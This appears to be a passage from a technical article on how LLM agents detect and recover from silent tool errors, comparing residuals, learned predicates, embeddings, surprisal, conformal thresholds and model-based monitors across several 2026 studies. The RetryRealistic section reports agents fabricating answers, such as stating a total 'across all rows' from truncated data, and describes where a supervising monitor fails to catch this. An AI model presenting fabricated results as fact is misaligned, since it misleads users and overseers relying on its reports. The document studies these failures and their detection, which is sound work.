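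Training may strengthen this tendency. One of AgentWorldBench's five ratings, consistency, is higher when a prediction agrees with earlier results, and Zuo and colleagues used the same ratings to train their models. This agreement is useful when the earlier results are correct. Neither AgentWorldBench nor GlobeBench measures how well a prediction would expose a wrong tool result, because both compare predictions only with correct results.

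MLE-World avoids the problem of a corrupted history because it reads only the current program and its context, not the earlier runs. But its description of the data comes from the same files that the program uses, so if a column contains wrong values, the prediction and the real output can both reflect the error. The logged runs could also introduce shared faults, as the tank's recorded data could. Ko and colleagues removed runs that failed because of problems with the computer system, such as network failures, so that the model wouldn't learn them as the program's normal behaviour.

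A prediction from a language model's general knowledge doesn't depend on the tool's database, but it can be out of date. If the model learned last year's price for a product, a tool that returns the current price will seem wrong.

An agent could apply the idea of the observer bank by removing the stock tool's earlier results from the history before asking for a prediction. The prediction would then no longer repeat the tool's errors, but it would be less precise. Without yesterday's result of 480, the agent can tell from the delivery and the sales only that the stock should have risen by 25. To predict 505, it needs another source, such as last week's shelf count and all deliveries and sales since then.

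## Comparing tool results with expectations in practice

An agent that has predicted a tool result still needs a way to measure how far the actual result is from the prediction. For the tank, one subtraction is enough, because the prediction and the reading are both in metres. A tool may return a number, a record with twenty fields, a page of text or a screenshot, and these need different kinds of residual.

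Suppose the stock-keeping agent expects 505 units and the tool returns 325 because it left out one of the shop's two storerooms. On days when everything worked, the difference between the result and the prediction had a standard deviation of 6 units, because of returns, damaged goods and sales between queries. The table shows five ways to compare the expected and returned counts.

| Residual | How the agent computes it | For a result of 325 |
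|---|---|---|
| Difference in a field | Subtract the expected value and divide by the usual spread | −180 units, or 30 times the spread |
| Failed predicate | Test the result against a rule that is either true or false | Passes "between 0 and 2,000", fails "within 18 of the stock balance" |
| Embedding distance | Turn both texts into vectors and compare their directions | Probably small |
| A model's judgement | Ask a language model whether the result fits | Yes or no |
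| Surprisal | Take the negative logarithm of the probability that a language model gives the returned text | High, if the model has worked out 505 |

### Differences field by field

The difference between the expected and returned values of a numerical field can be treated like the tank's innovation. Here d² = (−180/6)² = 900, far above a gate of 9. For a field with a fixed set of values, such as an order status, the program can only check whether the two values match. For a list, it can count missing and extra items. It has to ignore fields that change with every call, such as a timestamp.

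A three-sigma gate has a false-alarm rate of 0.27% only if the residuals are normally distributed, and stock residuals often aren't. Suppose the residual is zero on nine days out of ten, and on the tenth a return or a breakage moves it by 19 units up or down. The standard deviation is √(0.1 × 19²), or about 6 units, so a gate at 18 units would raise a false alarm every tenth day. For any distribution, Chebyshev's inequality limits the share of results that are k or more standard deviations from the mean to 1 in k². The limit is one in nine at three standard deviations and one in 900 at thirty. If the expected stock is 505, a result of 325 is therefore suspicious whatever the distribution, while a result of 486 may just reflect a breakage.

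### Rules that a result must satisfy

A predicate needs no measure of distance, and when it fails, it shows which property of the result is wrong. Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Outcome Monitors*, derive such rules automatically from recordings of fault-free runs. Their program looks for five patterns:

- a result repeats a value from the request
- a number is always positive
- a field takes only a few different values
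- one number is a linear function of another
- one date is never later than another

The method keeps a rule only if it held in every recorded example. On ToolMaze, a benchmark of multi-step tool tasks with injected faults, it produced about 15,000 rules from 400 fault-free runs in under two seconds, without calling a language model. The rules flagged 79.6% of silent faults and 1.39% of correct results. An earlier version that checked only the schema flagged 55% and 18%, respectively. If 1% of results were faulty, about 37% of the new version's alarms would be real, compared with about 2% of the reactions Kraishan measured in unaided agents.

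These rates depend heavily on the kind of fault. When Panthi and Abdelfattah injected faults based on a published classification of failures in real systems, the detection rate fell to 46% for faults outside the five patterns. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, tried the same method on tools that returned wrong counts. The rules raised an alarm in 3.5% of runs with a fault and 6.2% of runs without one, so an alarm was no evidence of a fault. The rules could miss a wrong count such as 325 because it was still a positive number in the right format.

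Dip and colleagues check counts with extra queries instead. For any two conditions A and B, a correct tool must satisfy

N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A)

where N is the number of matching records. Suppose a catalogue contains 120 red products, and the agent asks how many of them are also on sale. A tool that ignores the second condition returns 120. The program then asks for red products that are not on sale and gets 120 again, but 120 + 120 isn't 120. This is a parity relation among three results, and it needs no estimate of the correct count. It would miss a catalogue that has lost half its records, because all three counts would then be too low and still add up.

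The fault in this example is common. Dip and colleagues sent plausible but misnamed filters to 15 public research databases. Ten of them ignored at least one such filter and returned the count for the whole collection without a warning. The worst count was 691 times too large.

Predicates can also describe a screen. *PreAct* (Li, 2026) presents a system for agents that operate software by clicking and typing. After the agent first completes a task, PreAct turns the run into a small program that it can replay without a language model. Each step of the program has a stored predicate about the screen. For example, before typing a new contact's first name, PreAct checks that an input field labelled "First name" is visible. If the check fails, the full agent takes over from the current screen.

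The stored predicates had little effect on success. Over three matched sets of runs on a phone, the version with checks solved an average of 0.67 more tasks out of 15 than a version without them. Li attributes this to the benchmark's short tasks, in which the actual screen rarely differs from the expected screen.

Some of the predicates are also weaker than their names suggest. In the program that Li prints for adding a contact, the step named "first_name_entered" checks only that the "Last name" field is visible, so it would pass even if the first name were empty. One stored program went through the whole form and pressed Save without creating a contact. To prevent this, Li reruns each new program from a clean start and stores it only if a separate evaluator confirms the outcome. On three benchmarks, when the agent repeated its tasks, it completed between 1.75 and 2.6 more of them with this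 test than without it.

### Why embedding distance can miss a wrong digit

Free text has no fields to subtract. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, usually of several hundred numbers, so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors a and b is

cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|)

It equals 1 when they point the same way, and 1 − cos(a, b) can serve as the residual.

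This residual is weak because one vector has to represent the whole text. As a simplified model, suppose each word has its own unit vector, at right angles to all the others, and a text's vector is the sum of its words' vectors. If a result has 50 different words and one is wrong, the similarity is 49/50 = 0.98, whether the wrong word is the colour of the box or the number of units in stock. Rewording the text without changing its meaning might replace ten words and lower the similarity to 0.80, so the harmless change would produce a larger residual than the error.

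Real embedding models take context into account, but they can make the same mistake. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of two long sentences that differ only by the words "very well" and have a similarity of 0.96. Negating one of the sentences instead raised the similarity to 0.98.

Numbers are a particular problem for embeddings. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) tested 24 embedding models and found that for 19 of them, similarity depended more on how two numbers look than on how close their values are. An embedding may therefore rate a stock of 905 as a better match for the expected 505 than 498, because 905 shares two digits with 505 and 498 shares none. Yet 905 is off by 400, while 498 is off by an ordinary 7. The models in Sun and colleagues' calculator experiment similarly tended to detect changed characters more than changed values.

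*Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) tested 13 embedding models on a retrieval task in which the right answer depended on a numerical detail. On average, the models chose correctly 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They did best on decimals such as 0.5, at 62%, and no better than chance on four-digit whole numbers. A program should therefore compare numbers by extracting them from the text and subtracting, and use embeddings only for the rest of the text.

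### Expectations that save computation

An agent normally calls its language model once for every action, which is slow and expensive. It could plan several actions in one call, but if an early action fails, the later ones may no longer make sense. Zhu, Che and colleagues (2026), in *As Expected?*, address this with expectation-observation consistency verification, or EOCV. It works in four steps:

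1. The language model writes up to five actions and, for each, a short description of the expected outcome.
2. The agent carries out the first action and receives an observation.
3. A verifier compares the observation with the expectation. For text, it computes the cosine similarity of their embeddings, and they match if it is above 0.6. For images, it asks a vision-language model.
4. If they match, the agent continues with the next action. Otherwise it discards the remaining actions and plans again from the latest observation.

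In one test, an agent planned to put a glass cup in an oven, turn the oven on and wait. The expected result of the first step was "You move the glass cup to the oven", but the simulator reported that the oven wasn't open. The agent turned on the empty oven and waited when it didn't compare the two, but when it did, it discarded the rest of the plan and opened the oven.

Zhu and colleagues tested EOCV on household tasks described in text (ALFWorld), simple science experiments in text (ScienceWorld) and household robot tasks with images (EB-Habitat). The table gives the average reward, out of 100, and token use weighted by price.

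| Benchmark | One action per call | Batches without checks | Batches with EOCV | EOCV's tokens compared with one action per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 88.8 | 83.6 | 88.6 | 65% |
| ScienceWorld | 89.4 | 82.6 | 88.9 | 69% |
| EB-Habitat | 66.9 | 56.6 | 67.8 | 71% |

EOCV performed about as well as step-by-step execution while using 29–35% fewer tokens. Across 28 combinations of benchmark, model and planning method, the average difference in reward was 0.05 points (95% confidence interval −0.34 to 0.43).

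Two people also labelled 300 pairs of expectations and observations from each benchmark by hand to test the verifier. Embeddings had a precision and recall of 100% on ALFWorld, and 96.5% and 100% on ScienceWorld. On EB-Habitat, the vision-language model had a precision of 89.4% and a recall of 87.1%. Zhu and colleagues' counts for EB-Habitat imply that the model caught 202 of 232 mismatches but rejected 24 of 68 outcomes that matched, a false-alarm rate of 35%. Precision was high despite these false alarms because mismatches made up more than three-quarters of the sample.

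In EOCV, a false alarm only leads to another call to the language model. These results are weaker evidence about fault detection than they seem. The simulators mostly reply in standard sentences, so a successful action repeats the expectation almost word for word, and a failure produces a quite different sentence. That may be why rewards stayed largely stable when Zhu and colleagues varied the threshold. A wrong number is harder to catch, because in the simplified model of embeddings, changing only the number in the five-word sentence "505 units are in stock" leaves a similarity of 4/5 = 0.8, well above 0.6.

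EOCV also skips the comparison for actions that only seek information, such as looking into a drawer, because the agent can't predict what it will find. These made up 64% of actions in the text environments and 59% in EB-Habitat. A stock query would be in this group. Zhu and colleagues built the method for efficiency and did not test it on tools that return false results. The mismatches in their experiments came from actions that failed or had unexpected effects.

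### A language model as the judge

A developer can also ask a language model whether a result is credible, instead of calculating a distance. *Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)* (2026), for instance, describes a component called Silent Error Review, which prompts a model after each tool call to look for hidden errors. The model can recognise that "out of stock" and "0 units" mean the same thing, which a field comparison would miss, but its false-alarm rate is unknown until somebody measures it.

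Experiments by Dip and colleagues suggest that a judge's accuracy depends on the evidence it gets. Without any protection, seven agents gave a wrong answer in 74.0% of runs in which the tool returned a wrong count. When a judge reviewed the results and a program blocked those the judge rejected, 70.8% of answers were still wrong. When the judge also saw the counts from the extra queries, it flagged 82.4% of runs with a fault, and blocking on its verdict left 6.1% of answers wrong. It also flagged 13.9% of fault-free runs. A program that simply adds the numbers would avoid these false alarms, because a correct tool always satisfies the count equation.

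Zhu and colleagues likewise found that a language model was about as accurate as embeddings on the two text benchmarks, but it raised token use by 6% on ALFWorld and 15% on ScienceWorld.

### Surprisal

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, the unit of text it works with, so it can also assign a probability to a whole result. The surprisal of a result x in context c is −log P(x | c), measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. The agent doesn't have to write down one expected result, because the model assigns a probability to every possible result.

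For a normally distributed number, surprisal is another form of the gate's d². If the stock has mean 505 and standard deviation 6, the surprisal of a result is approximately

d²/2 + ln(6√(2π)) = d²/2 + 2.7

This gives 2.7 nats for 505 and 452.7 nats for 325. A language model's probabilities come from training rather than this formula, so they are usually less extreme.

A high surprisal can also have a harmless cause. Random order numbers are always surprising, because nothing in the context predicts them. Xu, Pedersen and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses*, dealt with this by scoring every result twice. S₀ is the surprisal per token when the model sees only the tool's schema. S₁ is the surprisal when it also sees the whole history, including the user's messages and earlier results. The difference is

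G = S₁ − S₀

In the stock example, the schema allows 2,001 values, from 0 to 2,000. If they are all equally likely, S₀ is ln 2,001 = 7.6 nats for each one. For a result of 505, G is 2.7 − 7.6 = −4.9, because the history makes this number easier to predict. For 325, G is +445. G changes sign when the result is about 19 units from the prediction, which happens to be close to the three-sigma gate at 18.

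Xu and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 53 customer-service tasks from the retail part of the τ²-bench benchmark. They replaced one order record with an error message, or changed a single field to a false but valid value. They compared the scores with those of the correct record at the same point.

| Fault | Cases | S₀ rose | G rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error message in place of the record | 53 | 53 | 45 |
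| Another customer's payment ID | 37 | 18 | 30 |
| False order status | 46 | 25 | 26 |

Given the schema alone, the error message was unlikely but the two false values were not, since S₀ rose for them in only about half of the cases, as it would by chance. The false payment ID could be detected from the history only if the correct ID had already appeared there. G rose in 30 of the 31 cases where it had, and in none of the 6 where it hadn't.

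G did no better than chance on the false order status. The user had usually described the order's state in words, so the model had to infer the contradiction instead of comparing two strings. A result that contradicts a calculation, such as the stock balance, might be just as hard for a model of this size.

The false status was also more dangerous than the false payment ID. Xu and colleagues looked at the model's most likely action after each fault. When an error message changed that action, the new one was a repeated query in 16 of 28 cases. When a false status changed it, the new action was never a check, and in 9 of 15 cases it was one that alters the shop's records. The false payment ID never changed the most likely action.

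An error message also made the next result more surprising in all 51 tasks that had a next call, even though that result was correct and identical in every condition. Similarly, if the tank's filter includes a spike in its estimate, the next reading can be far from the filter's prediction even though the reading is correct.

These figures aren't a detection rate, because Xu and colleagues measured whether G rose compared with the correct record, which a working agent never sees. They set no threshold and report no false-alarm rate. The agent also followed a prescribed sequence of actions, and the study covers one model and one type of record. Averaging over tokens also makes a single false number hard to detect, as it does with embeddings. If a model gives a false number a probability of 1 in 10,000, its surprisal is 9.2 nats instead of 2.7, but in a record of 200 tokens that raises the average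 by only 0.03 nats.

### A Kalman-style monitor for a search agent

*Kalman-Inspired Runtime Stability and Recovery in Hybrid Reasoning Systems* (Or, 2026) applies the idea of an innovation to an agent that searches for text over many steps. The agent's state is a vector that summarises what it has found so far, and this vector also serves as the prediction of the next search result. The monitor turns the actual result into an embedding and computes

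ν = 1 − cos(prediction, result)

It squares ν, divides the result by a constant S estimated from fault-free runs, and averages the last three values. It raises an alarm when the average exceeds the 95th percentile from fault-free runs.

The experiment used 120 episodes of 30 steps each, with questions from HotpotQA, a data set whose questions require combining several passages. From step 5 onwards, the search tool returned real but irrelevant passages, retrieved for a query from a different question. The monitor raised an alarm in 79.2% of the episodes, on average 7.8 steps after the fault began.

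A second version of Or's agent had no protection and kept adapting its state to the wrong passages, so its residual shrank while it moved further from the original question. The tank's filter absorbs a bias in the same way. The agent's nominal gain is 0.35. If the gain works as it does in the tank's filter, 65% of a mismatch remains after each step, close to the 61% in the tank.

Recovery was much rarer than detection. After an alarm, the protected agent could switch to another search tool, give new evidence less weight or return towards an earlier state. It recovered in 3% of the detected cases, or about three episodes, after an average of four steps. A case counted as recovered if the averaged residual fell below 85% of the alarm threshold. The residual can also fall that far when an agent adapts to wrong evidence, so the 3% figure doesn't show that the agent returned to the right question.

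The paper's other comparisons are hard to interpret. No episode recovered when the agent couldn't switch tools, as expected when the tool itself is at fault. But the complete system recovered less often than the version that gave all evidence its normal weight (19% of detected cases) and the version that never returned to an earlier state (11%). The unprotected agent also had alarms in only 7% of episodes. According to the published algorithm, the protected and unprotected agents behave identically until the first alarm, so the algorithm doesn't explain why their detection rates differ so much.

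The setup is also artificial. The agent wasn't designed to answer the questions well, its prediction is its own current state, and the fault replaces every search result with one on another topic. A subtle error, such as a wrong date in the right article, would barely change the embedding.

Or doesn't report how often the monitor raises an alarm in separate fault-free runs, so readers can't tell how many of the detections are due to chance. If the 95th percentile applies to each averaged value, 5% of these values exceed it without a fault. An episode has 26 of them from step 5 onwards, so if they were independent, 74% of fault-free episodes would have at least one false alarm. The true figure would be lower because neighbouring averages share two of their three values, and the 7% for the unprotected agent also suggests this.

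### Setting a threshold from fault-free runs

Most tool residuals don't follow a known distribution, so a developer can't look up a limit as for the tank. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (Ward, Ho and colleagues, 2026) shows how to derive a limit from fault-free recordings alone. In the study, a two-armed robot plugs in cables in a data centre. A learned world model predicts the next camera images and joint positions, and the residual is the difference between prediction and observation. The typical failure is a dropped cable rather than a faulty sensor, but the same calibration would work for tool results.

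The method is called conformal prediction. For each of n fault-free runs that the world model hasn't seen in training, the researchers smooth the residual over time and keep only its highest value. If a new run is also fault-free and comes from the same conditions, its highest value is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 values. The chance that it exceeds all the others is therefore at most 1/(n + 1), whatever the distribution.

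For example, setting the threshold at the largest deviation among 99 fault-free stock results gives a false-alarm rate of at most 1%. This would also work for the shop whose residual is usually zero and occasionally 19.

Ward and colleagues had only seven runs for calibration, so one fault-free run in eight, or 12.5%, would exceed even the highest calibration value. They aimed for 15%. The table shows the share of runs that the method classified correctly, averaged over 32 random splits of the fault-free recordings.

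| Residual | Fault-free runs | Failures | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 88.3% | 87.5% | 87.9% |
| The world model's own uncertainty | 87.9% | 95.1% | 92.0% |

The model's uncertainty, which it calculates before seeing the next image, detected more failures than its prediction error. Ward and colleagues suggest that a prediction can match the outcome by chance even when the situation is unusual. But each test included only nine failures and seven fault-free runs, and the results for fault-free runs varied by about 17 percentage points between divisions of the runs.

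The guarantee requires the calibration runs and the new runs to be exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability doesn't depend on their order. Ward and colleagues point out that wear, sensor drift or a different operator can break this condition. For a software tool, a new version could break it suddenly.

Predicates learned from recordings need calibration too. If a rule held in all n recorded examples, Dip and colleagues estimate its false-alarm rate as 1/(n + 2). Panthi and Abdelfattah's program accepts the rule "this number is always positive" after as few as three examples, when the estimated false-alarm rate is 20%. For an estimate of 1%, a rule must hold in 98 examples, almost as many as conformal prediction requires. The count equation needs no examples because it follows from what the query means.

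### False alarms over a long task

A false-alarm rate of 1% per call sounds low, but an agent may make hundreds of calls in one task. If false alarms are independent and each call has a rate p, the chance of at least one in n calls is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For 100 calls at 1%, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%.

| False-alarm rate per call | 10 calls | 100 calls | 500 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.39% (Panthi and Abdelfattah's rules) | 13% | 75% | 99.9% |
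| 1% | 10% | 63% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% | 22% |

False alarms are often not independent. If the agent wrongly believes that a supplier delivers boxes of ten, every stock check after a delivery may raise a false alarm. Fewer tasks then have false alarms, but each of those tasks has several.

To limit the chance of a false alarm to 5% in a task of 100 calls, the false-alarm rate per call must be about 0.05%. Calibrating a threshold for that rate on individual calls takes about 2,000 fault-free results. The alternative, following Ward and colleagues, is to keep only the highest residual from each task. Nineteen fault-free tasks are then enough to set a threshold with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 20 tasks. At 100 calls each, that is nearly as much data, but the threshold remains valid when residuals within a task are correlated. The residuals must be on a common scale,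 for instance by dividing each by its tool's usual spread. New tasks must also be similar in length to the calibration tasks, because a task of 500 calls has more chances to produce a high residual than a task of 100.

How much a stricter threshold reduces sensitivity depends on how precise the prediction is. If the stock residuals are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 6, reducing the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.05% widens the gate from 15 to 21 units, and a result of 325 is still far outside it. With only the rough guess of 500 units, give or take 100, the gate widens from 258 to 348 units, and the agent accepts 325 at either width.

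## What an agent can do after a mismatch

A mismatch doesn't show why a result and its prediction disagree. The tool may have returned a wrong value, the prediction may be wrong, the agent may have sent the wrong arguments, or the stock may have changed since the agent made its prediction. Each cause calls for a different response, and finding the right one can be harder than detecting the mismatch. For example, Or's search agent recovered in only 3% of the cases its monitor detected.

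### Four steps to find the cause

The stock agent expected 505 units and received 325. It can narrow down the cause in four steps, starting with the cheapest:

1. **Repeat the call.** If the answer is now 505, the fault was transient. Perhaps one storeroom's server had responded too late. A second 325 is weak evidence that the figure is right, because a cached answer or a systematic error also repeats.
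2. **Vary the arguments.** The agent asks for each storeroom separately. A new query often bypasses the cache, and the separate figures can show what the total left out.
3. **Ask an independent source.** Somebody counts the shelves, or the agent finds a record that doesn't come from the same database.
4. **Re-derive the prediction.** The agent fetches yesterday's stock, the deliveries and the sales again, and looks for entries it missed, such as transfers to another branch.

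The table shows the total that each step would give for six possible causes.

| Cause of the 325 | Same call again | Storerooms separately | Shelf count | New prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off error in the tool | 505 | 505 | 505 | 505 |
| Old answer in a cache | 325 | 505 | 505 | 505 |
| Tool leaves out the second storeroom | 325 | 505 | 505 | 505 |
| Agent's call named only the main storeroom | 325 | 505 | 505 | 505 |
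| Agent's first sales list was incomplete | 325 | 325 | 325 | 325 |
| 180 units went to another branch after the prediction | 325 | 325 | 325 | 325 |

As with the tank's signature matrices, the agent needs further evidence to distinguish causes with identical rows. It can reread its call to see whether it named only one storeroom. If the main storeroom alone holds exactly 325 units, an omission is more likely than an old cached total. The agent can use the date of the missing entry to tell an incomplete sales list from a later transfer.

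In this example, the tool leaves out the second storeroom. Repeating the call gives 325 again. The residual is −180, so if the tool left out that storeroom, a query for it alone should return 180. The agent writes this number down before sending the query. If the query returns 180, the agent can use 505 and report the fault, but if it returns a different number, such as 60, the agent has to look for another cause.

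*Sports Agent* (2026) describes a system for conversational data analysis that uses a similar test. It first reproduces the wrong value, then changes the query and checks whether the result matches a value predicted in advance. According to the paper, a match gives only local support to the suspected cause, because the change to the query may have affected more than one thing.

These steps are safe for calls that only read data. If the agent was recording a delivery, repeating the call could record it twice, so the agent should check the stock level before repeating the call.

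### Optional and mandatory checks

Agents often don't run a check unless something forces them to. *When Tools Lie* (Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 on 31 mathematics problems, replacing at most one tool result per problem with a plausible wrong one. The table gives the share of correct final answers when the agent received one of these wrong results.

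| Check | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 81.5% |
| Agent must reconsider before it submits | 100% | 100% |
| Agent may ask a fresh copy of the model | 79.3% | 80.0% |
| Agent may call a tool that checks by another method | 79.3% | 84.6% |

The agents used the optional checkers in only 26 of 109 trials, but they answered correctly in 25 of those 26. Mandatory reconsideration led each model to distrust a correct tool result in one of 31 fault-free problems.

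In 39 of the 55 trials with mandatory reconsideration, the agent made a different tool call after the wrong result. In 11 it repeated the same call, which gave the right value only because the researchers had altered a single call. A lasting fault would have produced the wrong value again. The problems were also easy enough to solve without a tool. For example, when a solver returned 8 as the only root of x² − 11x + 24 = 0, Haiku factored the expression itself and found the other root, 3. An agent can't work out a shop's stock without a tool, so the 100% may not hold for such tasks.

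### From a silent error to the final answer

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RITE*, followed agents from a silent tool fault to the end of the task. They recorded nine e-commerce workflows, which a company already used for purposes such as recommending products, running on inputs from production logs. In each recording, they chose an intermediate value that later steps depend on and made three versions of the task, one with the correct value, one with a plausible wrong value and one with an obvious failure. This gave 167 matched cases, or 501 tasks.

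Each agent started with the same recorded history and had up to 25 steps to finish. Repeating the original call returned the correct value, so the agent could recover in every case. The table shows the range over ten models.

| Version | Tasks solved | Agent noticed a problem and acted on it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct value | 72–83% | – |
| Obvious failure | 51–56% | 47–59% |
| Silent error | 28–40% | 21–34% |

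Zhang and colleagues say that silent errors roughly halve success. On average, the models kept 42% of the success rate they had with correct values. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, kept 53%.

A language model judged whether each task was solved. It agreed with the majority of three human raters on 76 of 100 sampled runs, and was stricter than they were on most of the other 24. The true success rates may therefore be higher than reported, but the same judge rated all three versions.

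In one case, a user had read an article about stocks, but the altered record listed its category as "Pet/Cat". GLM-5.2 looked at summaries of the user's videos, which had nothing to do with finance or pets. It took the lack of finance videos as confirmation and recommended cat food and litter.

Most agents failed at the first stage, noticing the error. On average across the models, they noticed the error and acted on it in 24% of runs. They noticed numerical errors, like the stock agent's, most often, at 34%, but their success rate with these errors was still only 30% of their rate without them.

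Many agents that noticed a problem did not fetch the value again. Of all runs with a silent error, only 147 (about 9%) included another call to the tool that had produced it. Among the runs where the agent had noticed the error, 65.5% succeeded with this extra call and 38.7% without it. The call returned the correct value in 87 of the 147 runs. In the other 60, it returned neither the correct value nor the original wrong one. Calls that weren't in the recordings went to live tools, which may explain some of these differences.

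Agents could also lose a correct value after fetching it. In one run, Qwen3.6-35B retrieved the right start and end times for a live stream and used them in its next call. Later it replaced them with a ten-minute window of its own and picked the wrong comment as the last one. Another agent merged two topics when the task was to choose one.

Agents still solved about a third of the tasks that contained a silent error, but a repeated call restored the correct value in only 6% of runs. Most successes must therefore have come another way, perhaps from other evidence in the history. Harmless errors explain little of the success, because the models still kept 41% of their success, instead of 42%, when Zhang and colleagues left out the 21 cases in which the wrong value wouldn't have changed the outcome.

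Zhang and colleagues then tried a remedy called State Checker, which required the agent to consider whether each tool result was trustworthy and whether to verify it before using it. They tested this with three models on 81 of the cases. All three detected more errors and fetched values again more often, and GLM-5.2 more than tripled its rate of repeated calls. Final success rose only modestly, and it didn't rise at all for Claude Opus 4.8. The comparison covers only cases with a silent error, so it doesn't show how often the extra step makes agents doubt correct results.

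### Why RITE has no stale values

Zhang and colleagues' classification of silent errors includes values that were correct but are now out of date, yet none of the 167 cases contains one. An agent needs earlier or dated evidence to recognise a stale value, and the agents in RITE didn't have it. Without such evidence an agent can only guess, so a test wouldn't measure its skill. The stock agent can recognise yesterday's 480 as stale only because it knows about the delivery and the sales since then.

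RITE's design also makes repeating a call more useful than it often is in practice. A repeated call could return the same stale cached value every time, and the storeroom could be missing every time too. Zhang and colleagues leave such lasting faults to future work, suggesting independent sources, other tools or a human check to deal with them.

### When the tool returns only some of the rows

Kaynar and colleagues included lasting faults in their test environment, RetryRealistic, which has 30 tasks that use a real file system, small databases and a local web server. Some faults disappear on half of all retries and others never do, but every task has another route to the answer. Four models (two sizes of Llama 3.1, DeepSeek V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5) completed 2,100 runs with nine types of fault.

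Kaynar and colleagues count an answer as a fabrication if the agent states it as fact but it is wrong or unsupported. An honest failure is a run in which the agent reports that the data are unavailable or gives no result. The table shows four of the nine faults.

| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Database locked | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |
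| Malformed output | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Truncated or partial data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| All nine faults | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% |

In one run with truncated data, an agent received only half of the rows but reported a total revenue of $32,000 "across all rows". The correct total was $48,750. The 38.3% probably understates the danger, because in 84 of the 307 runs with this fault, the truncation changed nothing, for instance when the result had only one row.

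Another experiment kept the faulty call the same and varied only what it returned. Agents fabricated an answer in 35.2% of runs when the call returned partial data, 19.8% when it returned an empty result, and 16.0% when it returned a refusal. Partial data gives an agent something to calculate with, so it has less reason to stop.

In 91% of the runs with partial or malformed data, agents also repeated the affected call at most once. Repeating it would have returned damaged data again, so a different query, such as one for the total number of rows, would have been more useful. Telling agents never to invent values reduced the overall fabrication rate from 17.3% to 13.7%, but with truncated data the rate rose slightly, from 38% to 40%. An agent that believes it has all the rows doesn't think it is inventing anything, so it has no reason to apply the instruction.

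### A monitor that checks the answer

Kaynar and colleagues also tested a monitor, which uses a stronger language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to supervise the agent. Once an error has appeared, the monitor reviews every step and can send the agent advice up to five times. It also has four checks for the final answer:

1. **Grounding.** A program extracts the main values from the answer and rejects it if none of them appears in any tool result.
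2. **Restatement.** If the answer contains no value to check, the program asks the agent to state its result and checks again.
3. **Recomputation.** If the task asks for a sum, average or count, the program calculates it from the rows the agent retrieved and rejects an answer that differs.
4. **Drift.** A language model checks the remaining answers for a different problem, namely whether the agent answered another question than the one in the task.

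The program runs the recomputation before the grounding check can reject an answer, because a correct total often doesn't appear in any tool result. After a rejection, the agent may revise its answer once. In an early version, a language model judged whether an answer was fabricated. Of its 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones.

| Version | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
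|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% |
| Monitor without the drift check | 54.7% | 13.4% | 31.9% |
| Full monitor | 56.3% | 10.8% | 33.0% |

The two Llama models gained the most. Claude Haiku fabricated less often, by 6.9 percentage points, but also gave 5.7 points fewer correct answers.

With truncated data, the full monitor reduced fabrication only from 38.3% to 32.1%. The monitor starts supervising after a visible error, and truncated data doesn't produce one. It never acted in 224 of the 324 runs with truncated data.

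Recomputation can't detect missing rows either. Let R be the sum of the rows the agent received and M the sum of the missing ones. The correct total is R + M, but the agent answers R. The program adds up the same rows and also gets R, so the residual is R − R = 0, however large M is. In the revenue example, both calculations give 32,000. Similarly, if the stock tool lists every item in the main storeroom, the list adds up to exactly 325. The stock relation exposes the error because yesterday's stock, the delivery and the sales don't come from that list.

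### Tools that return evidence

If the stock tool had returned "325 units, from one of two storerooms", the agent could have found the cause without another call. In *RSure-Agent*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to agents that analyse satellite and aerial images. They first examined 1,229 runs of existing agents on three benchmarks. Among the tasks that relied on tool results, 23–41% contained a wrong result from a tool that reported no error. In 82–93% of those tasks, the error reached the final answer. Unlike the faults in RITE and RetryRealistic, these errors occurred naturally.

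In RSure-Agent, each measuring or image-analysis tool returns a status, a result and evidence of how it obtained the result. The evidence includes the tool's settings, intermediate results such as the outlines of detected objects, and information about which data were valid. A program checks that the evidence is complete. A language model then compares the evidence with the image, without seeing the agent's earlier reasoning, and accepts the result, rejects it or requests more evidence. The final answer can use only accepted results.

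In one task, a tool measured the area of small vehicles as 506.6 m². The tool's outline showed that it had included a swimming pool. After a correction, the area was 34.2 m², within the accepted range.

The verifier also receives a score for how well the tool has performed on that type of task:

score = (successful calls + 1) / (all calls + 2)

Liu and colleagues calculated these scores from 10,795 earlier calls. The score is 0.93 for detecting objects in counting tasks and 0.32 for comparing images in change-detection tasks. A low score makes the verifier stricter. But a call counts as successful only if the whole task ended with a correct answer, so a reliable tool can get a low score just because its tasks are hard.

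With GPT-5, tool errors reached the final answer in 70–76% of the tasks where they occurred, down 21.3 to 25.9 percentage points depending on the benchmark. Accuracy on one of the benchmarks, EarthBench, rose from 64.9% to 68.1%. The agent solved only 47% of the tasks in which the verifier asked for more evidence and then accepted a result.

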